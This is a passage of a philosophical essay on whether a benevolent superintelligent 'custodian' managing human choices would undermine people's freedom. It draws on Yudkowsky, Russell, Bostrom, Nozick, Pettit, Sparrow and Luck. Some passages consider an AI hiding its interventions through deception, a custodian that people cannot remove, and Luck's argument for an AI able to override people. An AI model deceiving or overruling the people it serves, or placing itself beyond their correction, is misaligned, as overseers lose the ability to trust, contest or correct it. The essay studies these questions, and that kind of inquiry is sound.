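People could also end up in such an arrangement without voting on it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people become "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and political candidate because deciding is tiring. The paper predicts little resistance, since people already trade liberty for convenience. This may be too pessimistic, because people who leave the choice of a chocolate to chance, as most of Klusowski and colleagues' participants did, might not let a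 computer choose their partner. Still, a vote would not prevent this scenario, since each decision a person hands over may be voluntary even though she never agreed to hand over all of them.

### Keeping effort connected to results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, considered a related problem in *Free to Optimize*, part of a 2009 series of essays on what would make a good future enjoyable. In his example, an AI ensures that a man has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, so it gives him $250. He appears to have earned almost everything himself, but if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives him a million dollars and leaves him to earn what he can.

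| What the AI does | He works hard | He does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tops him up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives him $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

With the top-up, his work makes no difference to how much money he ends up with, just as where a spectator cuts the deck makes no difference to the card they get in the Criss-Cross Force. The flat gift is far larger, but with it every dollar he earns still makes him a dollar richer.

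Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that handing over $250 is the same act whatever calculation led to it, so it seems odd to care about the calculation. A commenter on the essay proposed the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less hard. This test is useful for judging a custodian. A climber's skill no longer affects her safety if the custodian guarantees that she will come home unhurt whatever she does, but it still matters on every other cliff if the custodian only forbids one.

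Yudkowsky himself suggests a world with no "meddling gods" and with better rules that are stable and simple enough to plan around. People do not beg for their aeroplane to be exempt from gravity, because they know that gravity has no exceptions. This favours an open custodian with fixed limits. But another commenter doubted that the rules could be simple, because what people want from them may be so complicated that applying the rules takes intelligence. Preventing an engineered pandemic, for example, might require judging what a particular laboratory intends, and a custodian that made such judgements would be meddling again.

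The essay also considers hiding the help. People who expect a rescue may stop trying, so an AI could pretend it would not step in. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might get away with this, but he objects that people can want to steer their lives, not just believe they do.

Yudkowsky also objects to help that is given openly. His *Amputation of Destiny* criticises the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, where superintelligent Minds run everything and people live in comfort for centuries. People there look for purpose in helping other civilisations, but a Mind could do the work better and faster. Yudkowsky rejects handing out such roles to "supply meaning" and wants the Minds off people's "playing field". A commenter replied that people need something like the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. The two positions are compatible if a custodian prevents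 conquest and leaves other work to people, a role close to the Gatekeeper's. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, agrees in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* that an AI which gave everyone whatever they asked for could take the joy and meaning out of life.

In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces. He worries more about people losing their abilities than about how free they feel. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to, and he thinks the habit of learning might decay very quickly if machines removed the need. Questionnaires about autonomy could miss this loss, because people who can do very little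 may still feel that their choices are their own.

Russell's refusing machine would still be managing people, because it would decide which struggles were good for them. He does not claim to have worked out an alternative. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he says that he keeps asking people to describe how a healthy life alongside superintelligence might work, and that nobody can.

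In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where no practical task requires human effort. He is fairly optimistic that pleasure and other goods could make up for the lost sense of purpose. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this world with "shallow" utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better. A custodian that prevented only serious harm would leave people in a shallow utopia, with many problems to solve for themselves.

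Bostrom also supposes that human nature would become fully malleable. A custodian might then skip the managed choices and alter people until they no longer minded having no choices. Russell rejected a similar idea when his interviewer suggested building conscious machines that enjoyed serving people. He replied that nobody would want a human being to live as a servant kept happy with drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't rule out changing people, but he would try changing their environment first.

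### Whether the feeling would be enough

A custodian that made everyone feel free might still deprive them of something that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine". As Kraut (2024) describes it, the machine gives a detached brain any illusory experience the person chooses. Nozick claimed that people would refuse to live in it and would be right to refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, he was arguing against *mental statism*, the view that only a person's mental states affect how well her life goes.

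A hidden custodian would fake much less than the machine. The sailor's friends and meals would be real, and only the connection between some of her choices and their results would be false. Someone who rejects the machine because its people are not real could therefore accept the custodian. But someone who wants to do things, not just experience doing them, has reason to reject both.

Experiments have cast doubt on Nozick's argument. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story and asked people to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now leave. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should want to get out. Many did not, and their answers depended partly on what sort of life awaited them outside. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real, which is an example of *status quo bias*. In *Reality Doesn’t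 Matter* (2025), he again blames that bias, along with fear of risk. But leaving could also have meant losing everyone the participants knew, so loyalty may explain some of their answers.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also blamed status quo bias. He later tried to remove the distortions step by step. Taking irrelevant details out of Nozick's story changed the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking them to choose for a stranger changed it by another 12 points, and making sure that neither life was the familiar one changed it by 12 more, for a total of 40.

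Mental statism could still be false, because reality may matter even if people refuse the machine for bad reasons. Defenders of Nozick also argue that the judgements of trained philosophers deserve more weight than a survey of people new to the problem, which the encyclopedia calls the expertise objection. Status quo bias is also a problem for a custodian's supporters. If people prefer the life they already know, those who grew up under a custodian would probably vote to keep it even if they would have been better off without it.

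The philosopher Eden Lin avoids the bias by not asking anyone to switch. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) summarises his comparison of two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. If the real life is better, something besides experience must matter. But because the experiences are identical, people give up nothing by preferring reality, so even a faint suspicion that it might be worth something is enough to decide their judgement. The comparison cannot show how much pleasure or safety people should give up for reality. *Nozick’s experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with less disruptive offers, such as a pill that produces pleasant experiences. A custodian is closer to the pill, since people would keep their bodies, homes and friends.

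If only experience matters, a deception that nobody discovers does no harm in itself. The sailor loses nothing by believing she changed her mind, provided she is as happy as she would have been at sea. The misery of finding out could still count against the hidden custodian, so the 84% chance of noticing something within a year would matter a great deal.

Kraut illustrates a problem with this view using a puzzle called McTaggart's oyster. The oyster feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for an enormously long time. If pleasure adds up, its life eventually contains more wellbeing than the best human life of normal length. By the same reasoning, a custodian could make up for a dull, closely managed life by making it long enough. People who find that hard to believe have a reason to doubt that pleasant experience is all that counts.

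### A kind master

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's *republican* theory, people's freedom depends on their power relations, so how they feel does not settle whether they are free. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of those affected as they see them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), freedom in this sense requires more than being left alone, since a master who never interferes still dominates. It also allows some interference, such as by laws that citizens control.

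Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that it would make people its pets. Even if it acted only in their interests, people would still need to be able to contest its decisions. Sparrow argues that consulting them first would not be enough, because a government remains answerable through its citizens' ultimate power to overthrow it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. On this argument, all three custodians would dominate their wards unless people kept the power to remove them.

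The political theorist Robert Dahl was a leading modern critic of *guardianship*, the old idea of rule by those who know best. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could have. His critics and followers would then have to decide whether the problem with guardianship was the guardians' ignorance or the lack of control over them. For Pettit it is the lack of control, which a wiser guardian would not solve.

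Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would try to please it as dogs try to please their owners. But he notes that the test relies on people usually having an accurate sense of their relationships. The experiments on card tricks and hidden steering give reason to doubt that they do. People who did not know a custodian existed would not try to flatter it, and they might pass the test with each other while it controlled them all.

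Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. A perfectly good God would also dominate people in Pettit's sense, since nobody could overrule or remove God. Anyone who would still like such a God to exist must think some domination is acceptable. Luck then imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would allow the attack, while one that could override people would stop it, and that future seems better. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with letting the right kind of ruler step in for the right reasons.

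The alien example concerns people who are about to harm someone else, so it supports a custodian's power to stop a terrorist from releasing a virus much better than its power to stop a sailor who endangers only herself. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who may have to dominate their children to care for them properly, but admits that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Parents' control also ends when their children grow up, while a custodian's control might be permanent.

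Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. People living under one would need a way to find out whether it was and to act on the answer, so they would need the power to contest its decisions that Sparrow asks for. That power might not make them content, since a limit they had some chance of overturning could anger them more than a final one. A custodian designed only to keep people calm would therefore have a reason to deny them the control that freedom, as Pettit defines it, requires.
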